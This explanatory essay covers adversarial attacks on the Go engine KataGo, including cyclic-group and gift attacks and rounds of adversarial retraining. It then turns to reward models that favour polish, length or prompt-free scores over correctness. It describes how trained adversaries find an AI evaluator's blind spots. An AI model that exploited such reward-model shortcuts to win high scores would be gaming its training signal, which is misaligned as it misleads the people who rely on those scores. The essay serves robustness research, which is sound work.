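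After Tseng and colleagues beat KataGo's December 2023 network, Wu added positions from their attacks to its training. They responded with an adversary that exploits a larger, more elongated loop, and it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Their attacks also included one that involves no loop, the gift attack, but it worked less well against heavy search.

The May 2024 network had received over twice as much of this special training as the May 2023 network. The extra examples may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but they didn't teach KataGo to handle cyclic groups in general.

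#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues automatically alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary, starting with the unrepaired KataGo and the original adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would learn a defence without forgetting how to play ordinary Go. They then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

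At 256 visits, each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat the earlier adversaries. The final version would have seemed repaired to someone who tested it only against known attacks.

The last adversary in the series still won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits, although it was trained with only about a quarter as much compute as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary, starting from an early copy of Wang and colleagues' program that beat KataGo without using a cyclic attack. This adversary had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, but it also learned a cyclic attack, which used a long loop and left many of its own stones one move from capture.

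This separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final version's compute, won 81% of its games against that version at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and its progress had stalled by then. So the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection, but that protection depended heavily on the amount of search and on which adversary KataGo faced.

All nine adversaries in the series exploited cyclic groups. They differed in the size and location of the loop and, above all, in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a person and don't make the defence harder, but KataGo often failed when it met a new variation. Its defence against each adversary covered many different games, so it did better than the kernel models that apply a learned exception only to one exact combination. But its training didn't produce a rule that covered the next kind of loop.

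#### Replacing the network

The engines that lost to the original attack probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A large loop extends across much of the board, so such a network might miss it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. The engine learned only from games against itself, so it did not copy judgements from a convolutional engine.

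The new engine won two of three games against Go professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. But after Tseng and colleagues trained the original adversary further against the engine, it lost 78% of its games to that adversary at 65,536 visits. It also lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer.

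Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the vulnerability. Their result shows that an engine can have the flaw without a convolutional network, but architecture may still matter, because the transformer engine had 563 GPU days of training and KataGo had more than 15,000. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

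### What the repairs did achieve

The two repairs based on attack positions reliably stopped the attacks used to train them. All the new attacks needed further training. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences.

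A repair that forces attackers to use more compute can be useful without removing every error, because an optimizer with limited compute may never reach the errors that remain. However, the protection was uneven. When the separate adversary faced the final version of KataGo at 256 visits, it won more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo. The attack needed much more compute only when KataGo used heavier search. This suggests that the repaired network still misjudged positions that were easy to find, and that KataGo avoided them largely through search.

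The attackers could also query KataGo as often as they liked, and it learned nothing while they practised. A real-world adversary might lack these advantages. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine might defend itself better if it updated during an attack. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to generate attacks so that training can include many more. If developers can protect an engine against each known attack with little effort, they might make it safe by finding enough of the remaining attacks.

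### KataGo's robustness in 2026

Later work shows that the type of network affects how often the cyclic attack succeeds. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with one that replaces three of the blocks with transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%.

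Because the two networks were trained on the same games, this is a fairer test of architecture than comparing KataGo with the separately trained transformer engine. It also shows that a network can have the flaw without learning from self-play, which Tseng and colleagues had named as a likely remaining cause. But the 24 games came from an attack on KataGo, not from an adversary trained against the mixed network. KataGo's repaired versions also resisted the old attack but then lost to new ones.

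In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026), Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of cyclic groups. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", since nobody knows how to make a neural network truly reliable on such positions.

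His reason is the number of possible combinations. A race between two groups can depend on how many liberties each has, which of those they share, the size of their eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Developers can add thousands of examples and still miss an arrangement with a large enough loop and awkward enough details to make the network fail. Wu gave no error rates, so we can't tell from his account how rare these failures have become. His two claims are compatible, because a network can be right about nearly every circular position people have collected and still lose to a program that searches for the exceptions.

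KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not mention cyclic groups. The earlier transformer engine gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone removes the flaw, though the mixed network suggests it might make failures less common. Published attacks on the new networks are hard to find, and the latest published test of an official KataGo network against a freshly trained adversary seems to be of the May 2024 version. The effort needed to beat the current version is therefore unknown.

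## Why Go networks misjudge circular groups

A person who has played Go for a few months can often save a circular group of stones that KataGo would lose. In an online discussion in 2023, David Wu suggested that KataGo's network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails when a group forms a loop.

### Passing counts from stone to stone

KataGo's convolutional layers combine information from three-by-three squares of points, so most information crosses the board one step at a time over many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. The calculation at one stone might receive a count of three liberties from the east, add that stone's one liberty, and pass a count of four to the west. Other counts travel the opposite way, and the group's total is the sum of the counts from each side and the stone's own liberties.

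Suppose eight stones form a chain, numbered 1 to 8 from west to east, and stones 1, 4 and 6 each touch one liberty. A running count of liberties from west to east is 1 after stone 1, 2 after stone 4 and 3 after stone 6. At stone 5, the count from the west is 2 and the count from the east is 1, for the correct total of 3. The method also works for a group with branches, because the count from each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

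If stone 8 also connects to stone 1, the chain becomes a ring. The count is still 3 after one trip around the ring, but then it returns to stone 1 and the network adds the same liberties again. The count is 6 after two trips and 9 after three, although the ring has only 3 liberties. At one stone per layer, three trips take 24 layers, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers. If counts travel in both directions, double counting begins once each has gone halfway around.

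This ring is only a diagram, since eight stones on a real board form a ring around a single point. Wu expects networks to judge rings that small correctly, because a few layers can recognize the whole shape and such rings are common in ordinary games. The error should appear in large rings that are not already safe for some other reason.

### Two rules that almost always agree

Wu describes two rules that a network could learn. The correct one collects all the empty points next to the group and counts each of them once. The other starts at one stone and works outward. If $\ell(s)$ is the number of liberties next to stone $s$, the count that $s$ passes to its neighbour $p$ is

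$$c(s, p) = \ell(s) + \sum_{t \ne p} c(t, s),$$

where the sum covers every other stone $t$ connected directly to $s$. The condition $t \ne p$ stops the count from turning straight back. The rule also needs a correction for an empty point that touches the group on several sides, since two stones would otherwise both count it.

The two rules agree on any group without a large loop. On a loop, the second rule never finishes, and in a neural network it stops only when the layers run out. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to search a graph and forget to record which nodes it has visited. Keeping that record takes extra memory, so the correct rule is harder for a neural network to learn. Wu estimates that the simpler rule works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training puts very little pressure on the network to replace it.

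KataGo probably doesn't miscount literal liberties, though, because its input includes basic liberty counts. Wu has since recommended looking at eyes instead. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, the ring appears to have two eyes, and groups with two eyes are almost always alive in the training data, whatever surrounds them. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and the stones around it are safe. A miscount of eyes therefore fits KataGo's extreme confidence better.

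Loops break another rule about eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says the usual test for a false eye is whether the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group has two eyes that look false by this test, but both are real because the stones around them are connected around the loop. Applying the test would make a network underrate the group, whereas counting an eye twice would make it overrate one. Wu's first additions to KataGo's training addressed both errors. According to Wang and colleagues, he spent hours adding examples by hand that showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that looked false but were real.

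### Breaking the loop

One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted Wu's account because KataGo solves many problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his account, since KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one. He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged, cutting the ring but keeping the inner group surrounded and preserving the other features that mattered to the fight. KataGo no longer misjudged the edited positions. The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

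Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on three pairs of positions. They built one pair by hand, took one from a person's game against KataGo, and based the third on a game played by their adversary. In one position of each pair, they broke the ring or left it incomplete by recolouring one or two stones or moving one stone a single space. The best move stayed the same, no group gained or lost a liberty that mattered, and the score changed by at most a point. For the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards drastically differently.

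These comparisons are much better evidence than a lost game because they change the ring and hold nearly everything else fixed. They show that something about the closed shape causes the error, but not that counts travel around it, since a network that had never learned how to handle rings might behave the same way.

Wang and colleagues' other observations are harder to explain by counting. In a sample of games their adversary lost, it had always set up either a ring or a ring with one stone missing, and they suspect that KataGo's network treats the incomplete ring as complete. A strict count along connected stones would stop at the gap, but Go players also treat two stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, and the network may do the same.

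The other observation comes from early in the adversary's training, when it could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search. The adversary won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but most of those groups were not rings, so the network seems to have had trouble with large groups in general. Rings became the main target later, when the adversary was learning to beat KataGo with search.

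### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, for the two boards in each pair. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for each point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less clearly in the third, where the ring was safe anyway.

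In a control test, moving an unrelated stone in a position where the ring was already broken did not make the channels stand out, so they don't respond to just any small change. Training KataGo on circular positions also changed these channels much as breaking the ring did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the channels at layer 26 may show the effects of an error that starts elsewhere. When they compared versions of KataGo from before and after the special training, clear differences appeared several layers earlier, especially around layers 21 and 22. They also only observed the channels and did not reset them to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved, so their results don't establish where the error starts.

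To test Wu's hypothesis directly, researchers would first find activations that track liberties or eyes in ordinary groups. If he is right, those activations should be too high on a ring, and lowering them should correct the estimated chance of winning. Published tests of this kind on rings are hard to find. In the 2023 discussion, a researcher who had studied the network of Leela Zero, another Go engine, said that a team studying a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

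The methods for such a test exist. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracts interpretable features from a chess network, traces how they lead to a move, and checks the result by intervening on those features. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) is closer to the question of combinations because it breaks a Go value network's score into the effects of particular groups of stones. In one position, the network treated one trio of stones as good for white and another trio, which shared two of the same stones, as good for black. Professional players could not explain why. The network may have picked up a real pattern that the players had missed, or it may have been wrong, and the effects alone are not enough to tell which.

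Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that the design of convolutional networks and a lack of data together explain most of the problem, but he thought some details might be wrong. He said he had no direct evidence for the faulty counting rule. In the later interview with Go Magic, he said people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues discovered the gift attack, which takes three moves and depends on superko, a rule against endless repetition. These games used positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

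1. KataGo has a single stone next to an empty point and plays a second stone there. This is the gift.
2. The adversary plays one stone that captures both.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone at once. But this would recreate the board as it was before the gift, so the rule forbids it.

The adversary's stone stays on the board, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Even without the rule, recapturing would have gained KataGo nothing, because it would only have restored the previous position.

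The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is already superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took about 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

According to Wu, the network overgeneralizes from a common shape. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, but usually with the moves in a different order, so the repetition rule doesn't apply and the shape is harmless. The choice between versions of the rule also makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. Under another version, situational superko, a position counts as repeated only if the same player is also next to move. Before the gift it was KataGo's turn, and after the recapture it would be the adversary's, so the recapture would be legal and the same sequence could be harmless instead of disastrous. KataGo receives the rules of the current game as an input,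 but its predictions did not change when Wu changed the superko rule in these positions.

This is the clearest case in Go of familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination. The shape, the order of moves and the rule are each usually harmless, but together they reverse the result. In the terms of the two-trait example, the missing term is the product of all three parts, and an evaluator could leave it out even if it had learned every part and every pair correctly.

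KataGo has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, but it presumably doesn't help in time, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones. Before the gift, the network has to predict that the rule will matter two moves later, which almost never happened in its training.

Search can discover this by playing the moves out, which is probably why the gift attack works poorly when KataGo searches more. Rings are harder to discover this way. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, each from the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

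Wu's explanation is a guess, and nobody has counted how often the full combination occurs in KataGo's training games, so it may be very rare rather than entirely new. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network. But the next adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained started from a cyclic attack, so its games are weak evidence of whether a fresh search would find another attack like the gift attack.

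### Architecture, self-play, rarity or a missing concept

The transformer engine also lost to a cyclic attack, so convolutions aren't necessary for the flaw. Tseng and colleagues considered whether their 16-layer transformer was too shallow to process a large ring. If so, it should have done better on small boards, where a ring is shorter. But it still lost on 13×13 boards, and it badly misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board.

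They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower level of play. Architecture may therefore make some difference, as the mixed network of Ju and colleagues also suggests. But KataGo's own network also uses information from across the board. Wu told Go Magic that one of the first things he tried was adding parts that collect information from the whole board within a single layer. A network can therefore have access to the whole board and still not learn the right rule about rings.

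*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports a related difficulty in a language model. The model had to say whether a move leaves a group in atari, meaning with exactly one liberty. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions in which a small local change turned an atari move into one that was not. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs and called both atari in 58.1%. It was also less accurate for larger groups. This shows that convolutional Go engines are not the only systems that have difficulty tracking the liberties of a large group, although the test doesn't involve rings.

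Self-play could produce the flaw even if the architecture didn't contribute. When KataGo plays itself, both sides use the same network. If that network rates a vulnerable ring as safe, the side that could capture it has little reason to try, so the ring is seldom captured in these games. An opponent that judged the ring differently would quickly expose the mistake. But self-play can't be necessary, because Ju and colleagues' networks had the flaw after learning from human games. Such captures are also rare in human play. Wu says that a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world.

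Another participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that KataGo might learn to treat rings in one corner as dangerous, forget this while learning about another corner, and repeat this cycle forever. The nine rounds of attack and defence don't support the prediction of forgetting, since later versions of KataGo still beat the earlier adversaries.

The rarity of circular groups explains more. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in less than 0.1% of games. When he added circular positions to a few tenths of a percent of the training games, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months. He took this as a sign that such positions had previously been much rarer than that.

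Yet rarity can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, about 18% of training games were against ring-building adversaries, compared with 0.08% in Wu's first repair, and KataGo still lost. Many particular kinds of ring were still uncommon in its training, even though rings in general had become common.

Tseng and colleagues instead describe the failure as a missing feature: the networks lack the cyclic shape, which amateurs learn easily. On this view, the ring is a part the networks lack rather than a new combination of parts they know. Which description applies depends on how one divides the board into parts, but theirs seems more useful for rings.

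A short program can count the training games that contain a ring, so this distribution shift is hidden only from people who haven't thought to look for rings. The gift attack is a better example of a hidden shift, because someone who carefully counted each shape and each rule separately would still have found plenty of examples of both.

### Why fixing some rings leaves others

Once rings are common in training, combinations become a problem again, this time among the features of rings. Wu lists many ways in which circular fights can differ:

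- the size of the ring, and whether its stones connect solidly or loosely
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none, and whether the eye is of the two-headed-dragon kind
- whether the group inside is dead, alive or unsettled
- whether the ring is racing an outside group for liberties, making eyes of its own, or both
- how many liberties each group has, and whether some of them take extra moves to fill or depend on a ko, a fight in which the players can keep recapturing single stones
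- whether there is another ring inside the first

Ignoring ring size and liberty counts, and treating the other differences as independent, gives about 720 kinds of fight. Five ring sizes and ten possible liberty counts for each of two groups raise the total to 360,000. A share of 0.08% provides 800 games per million, or about one for each of the 720 kinds. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because many of these differences won't change who wins and one game contains many positions. But it suggests why Wu expects added examples to miss some arrangements.

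The adversaries in the nine rounds moved through this list. The first kept a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large one there. The seventh and eighth used between one and three kos, and the ninth began with two kos before switching to a small diamond of stones. Capturing the inner group before the ring dies would almost certainly beat them all.

Ordinary fights between groups vary as much as fights involving rings, and some are hard even for professionals. KataGo handles ordinary fights well because self-play produces enormous numbers of them. Wu thinks it misjudges rings because too little of this knowledge carries over to them. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that still fools KataGo, and has little reason to look for others after finding it. The attacks researchers have seen are therefore a poor guide to how many remain.

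The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which led the adversary to a narrow attack.

### From game results to human judgments

A rule that is right in more than 99.9% of cases can cause a serious error in an evaluator if nothing in training penalizes the exceptions. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misjudged circular groups, as KataGo does. Evaluators trained separately on similar data can therefore share an error, so agreement among reward models would be weak evidence that they are right.

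The frequency of such errors in Go is harder to generalize to other domains. A single stone can decide whether a large group lives, and that group can decide the game, so Go is full of interactions in which a small change has a large effect. Changing one sentence usually affects the quality of an essay less. Judging computer programs or prescriptions is more like judging Go positions, because one wrong character can break a program and one added medicine can make a prescription deadly.

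KataGo began with random weights and learned only from Go. Reward models usually start from language models, so they may already have the concept that a new combination requires. This could make some errors rarer, but we can't tell from the Go experiments by how much.

The labels also differ, because Go games have definite results, while the preferences used to train a reward model can be mistaken even when the data include the right combination. Rings are an unusually favourable case because people judge them correctly once they see them. Showing raters more examples of a bad combination should help if they can recognize it as easily as Go players recognize a ring that will be captured, but if the raters misjudge it as well, the reward model will learn the same mistake from their labels.

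## How reward models score unfamiliar combinations

Researchers test reward models on pairs of answers for which they already know the better one. They might add an error to a copy of a correct answer, or swap the answers to two questions. The reward model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. These tests involve no optimizer, so they can show that a reward model scores some combination incorrectly, but not how often an optimizer would find that combination.

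### What the training loss leaves open

A reward model learns by minimizing the loss

$$L = -E\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Any trait that widens this gap in the right direction lowers the loss, even if the rater didn't care about that trait.

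Suppose every chosen answer in the training data is both correct and polished, and every rejected one is neither. Let the score be $w_q q + w_p p$, where $q$ is 1 for a correct answer, $p$ is 1 for a polished one, and each is 0 otherwise. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then $w_q + w_p$ in every training pair, so weights of 5 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 1 and 4. But when a correct, plain answer is compared with a wrong, polished one, the gap is $w_q - w_p$, which is 5 with the first weights and −3 with the second.

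Training can easily produce weights like 1 for correctness and 4 for polish. If polish changes the model's internal features twice as much as correctness does, a linear model that starts from zero also learns a coefficient twice as large for polish. The two factors multiply, so polish affects the score four times as much. Such a model would be 99% confident in the right answer when only that answer is polished, as in training, and 73% confident when both are. When only the wrong answer is polished, it would be 95% confident in the wrong one.

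A model that credits polish in this way has learned a shortcut, and the harm becomes visible only when an answer has one of the two traits without the other. If the traits always occurred together in training, such an answer is also a novel combination, and the problem is the same as with the pink flamingos and grey elephants.

But a model can learn a shortcut even when no combination is missing from its training data. If raters chose the longer answer in 80% of the training pairs, a model that looks only at length would be right about those 80%, even though the other pairs contradict its rule. A missing combination can also mislead a model that has learned no shortcut, as with the two medicines. The remedies differ too, because training on pairs of equally polished answers would correct the weight the model gives to correctness in every answer, but it can't reveal an interaction that none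 of those answers contains.

### Good answers to the wrong question

The loss also lets a reward model ignore the prompt when ranking answers. If the score is $h(x) + g(y)$, one number for the prompt plus one for the answer, then $h(x)$ cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores, and the model ranks them the same way under every prompt. It can still fit the training data, because a given pair of answers usually occurs with only one prompt.

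Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions that shows when a reward model fails to check whether an answer fits its prompt. Each item has two similar prompts and the preferred answer to each. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Both answers are good, so a reward model can choose correctly only by checking which one fits the prompt. The items come from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing.

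Shen and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. The table gives averages over the four.

| Task | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right answer for a prompt | 53.6% | 82.8% |
| Choose the right prompt for an answer | 49.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank ordinary pairs of answers | 75.6% | not reported |

The human figures are rough because they come from majority votes of three of the researchers on 100 items. Still, the reward models did barely better than guessing. A model that ignored the prompt would get about 50% on the first task, since it would score the same answer higher for both prompts and be right for one of them.

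The result on choosing a prompt is less damaging than it looks, because training never compares scores across prompts. Adding the same number to all of a model's scores for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, and an optimizer that has to answer a given prompt couldn't exploit the shift.

Choosing an answer is a fair test of a novel combination because ordinary preference data pair each prompt with answers written for it, so they rarely include a fluent answer to a neighbouring question. The test prompts and answers were also new to the models, but the same models reached 75.6% on ordinary test pairs that were just as new. New text alone therefore can't explain the drop. Part of the drop may come from the test being harder, because ordinary pairs include some obviously bad answers.

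Two simple changes raised accuracy slightly, to 57.3% on choosing answers and 54.1% on choosing prompts. Shen and colleagues replaced some training answers with versions that used synonyms, and they averaged each score with the scores of similar training examples. Training on extra items in the format of the test helped more. In the preprint of the same work, *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), models with this extra training averaged between 62.9% and 76.6%, still below human accuracy. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

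Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on recombined prompts and answers from two of its training datasets. They kept each pair of answers and replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

Only the pairing was new in this experiment, so it exactly fits the definition of a novel combination. But the experiment doesn't show that the model ranked the answers wrongly. Two answers about cooking are equally useless to someone who asked about physics, so the right gap between their scores is probably close to zero, and ranking either one first does little harm. The experiment mainly shows how much of the gap comes from the answers alone.

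Mao and colleagues measure that share by splitting each gap into a prompt-free part, $\Delta_0$, and a remainder that depends on the prompt. They choose $\Delta_0$ so that

$$E_x\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta_0\big)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap under prompt $x$ and the average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to produce these two answers. Once $\Delta_0$ is gone, the model has no preference between the answers on average. If the gap is 4 under one prompt and 2 under another equally likely one, $\Delta_0$ is 3, and the prompts contribute +1 and −1.

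Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which answer pairs to train on first. A pair with a large gap teaches the model little about prompts, because the answers alone are enough to identify the right choice, so the method saves such pairs for later. In one test, they built a dataset in which 80% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. A small model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

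Another test added copies of training prompts with a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers to match. A reward model that uses the prompt can learn from both versions, but one that scores the answers alone gets contradictory labels. Ordinary training reached 46.4% on RewardBench and the new method reached 51.6%, close to the 52.0% of a model trained without the altered copies.

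The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82%, using 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and an eight-billion-parameter model. This is a large gain in general accuracy, but RewardBench doesn't isolate new pairings of prompts and answers. The method also adds no combinations to the data, so it can't provide the correct score for a missing one.

### Wrong answers in a better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can separate an answer's content from its style. It has a right answer and a wrong answer for each of about 1,300 prompts on general chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard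 if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The table shows four of the nearly 40 reward models they tested. Guessing would give 50% at every level.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

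The Skywork model had the best overall average, but on hard comparisons it got only 28.4% right in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR did slightly better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one, so a bias toward elaborate answers is common but not universal.

A fixed score bonus for elaborate style would explain most of Skywork's fall in accuracy from 74.7%, without any interaction between style and correctness. If the score differences between right and wrong answers follow a normal distribution, and a more elaborate style adds a constant, the easy and normal results predict a hard accuracy of about 54%, which is higher than the actual figure.

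RM-Bench is good evidence that reward models use a shortcut, but weak evidence about how they score novel combinations. Liu and colleagues didn't control what the models had trained on, and large preference datasets probably contain plenty of wrong answers with neat headings. They are probably less common than right answers with neat headings, which is enough to teach a model to treat neat headings as a sign of correctness.

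Their example about Schrödinger's cat adds a further cause, a bias toward longer answers. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The extra length added only 0.19 points, but this was enough to put the wrong answer ahead because the error had lowered the score by only 0.01. A reward model that penalized the error by more than 0.19 points could have the same length bias and still score the correct sentence higher.

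This also limits what developers can gain by scoring traits separately. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so a developer could in principle ignore the verbosity score. But its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary reward models with models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate scorer. A DPO model scores an answer by how much this training raised the answer's log probability. When both kinds of model used the same data, the DPO models scored between two and about five percentage points higher on RM-Bench. They did worse than the ordinary reward models when their scores left out the probabilities from the original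 model, before DPO training. One possible reason is that comparing against the original model removes credit for features it already favoured.

All these scores date from October 2024, so they don't describe the best reward models of 2026. They do show that a reward model can be accurate on style-matched answers and still rely heavily on a shortcut.

### Translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on text unlike its English training data. The prompts were texts to summarize, and the answers were summaries. The team translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

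| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The calibration error is the average difference between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Translated summaries increased this error, mainly because accuracy fell more than confidence did.

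A French word is a new part for a model that learned its preferences from English, so this experiment is mostly about novel parts. It also includes one new kind of pairing, an English prompt with French summaries, but the pairing itself doesn't seem to lower performance further. Translating only the prompt lowered performance by 2.0 percentage points, and translating only the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9, close to the sum, even though the prompt and summaries were again in the same language. Some of the loss may also come from the machine translation, which can make the differences between two summaries less clear.

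LeVine and colleagues also randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words at increasing rates. Accuracy fell much less when they scrambled the prompts than when they scrambled the summaries. Even completely random prompts did less harm than they expected, although nobody can judge a summary without the text it summarizes. Mao and colleagues found a consistent result two years later in a different reward model.

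Scrambling the summaries also affected the model's confidence, which is more relevant to hidden shifts. With moderate scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With extreme scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text. The model's confidence was most misleading on text that still looked fairly normal. Novel combinations of familiar parts may look even more normal, but results from scrambled words can't show whether they cause the same overconfidence.

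LeVine and colleagues used the reward model's scores to detect unfamiliar text, treating low scores for both answers as a warning sign. This method distinguished translated summaries from English ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 73%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But it is badly suited to finding overrated combinations, because a high score makes an input look more familiar.

### Pairs that change one attribute

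If the training data don't separate correctness from style, developers can create examples that do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces a method for this called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair.

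A rewrite often changes other things as well. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, and the new pair would then teach the model that length is good. Srivastava and colleagues therefore take the same two answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label them a tie. For ties they use the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is smallest when the gap $\Delta$ is zero. They do the same with answer pairs from the original data.

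These ties add pairings of prompt and answer that ordinary preference data lack, and they penalize a model that ignores the prompt. A model that uses the prompt can score two answers correctly both under their own question, where one should win, and under the unrelated question, where they should tie. A model that ignores it must give the answers the same score gap in both cases. Its best compromise is a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which is too small for the first case and too large for the second.

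The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models that start from Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers at once. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairings of prompts and answers.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Harder chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
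| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

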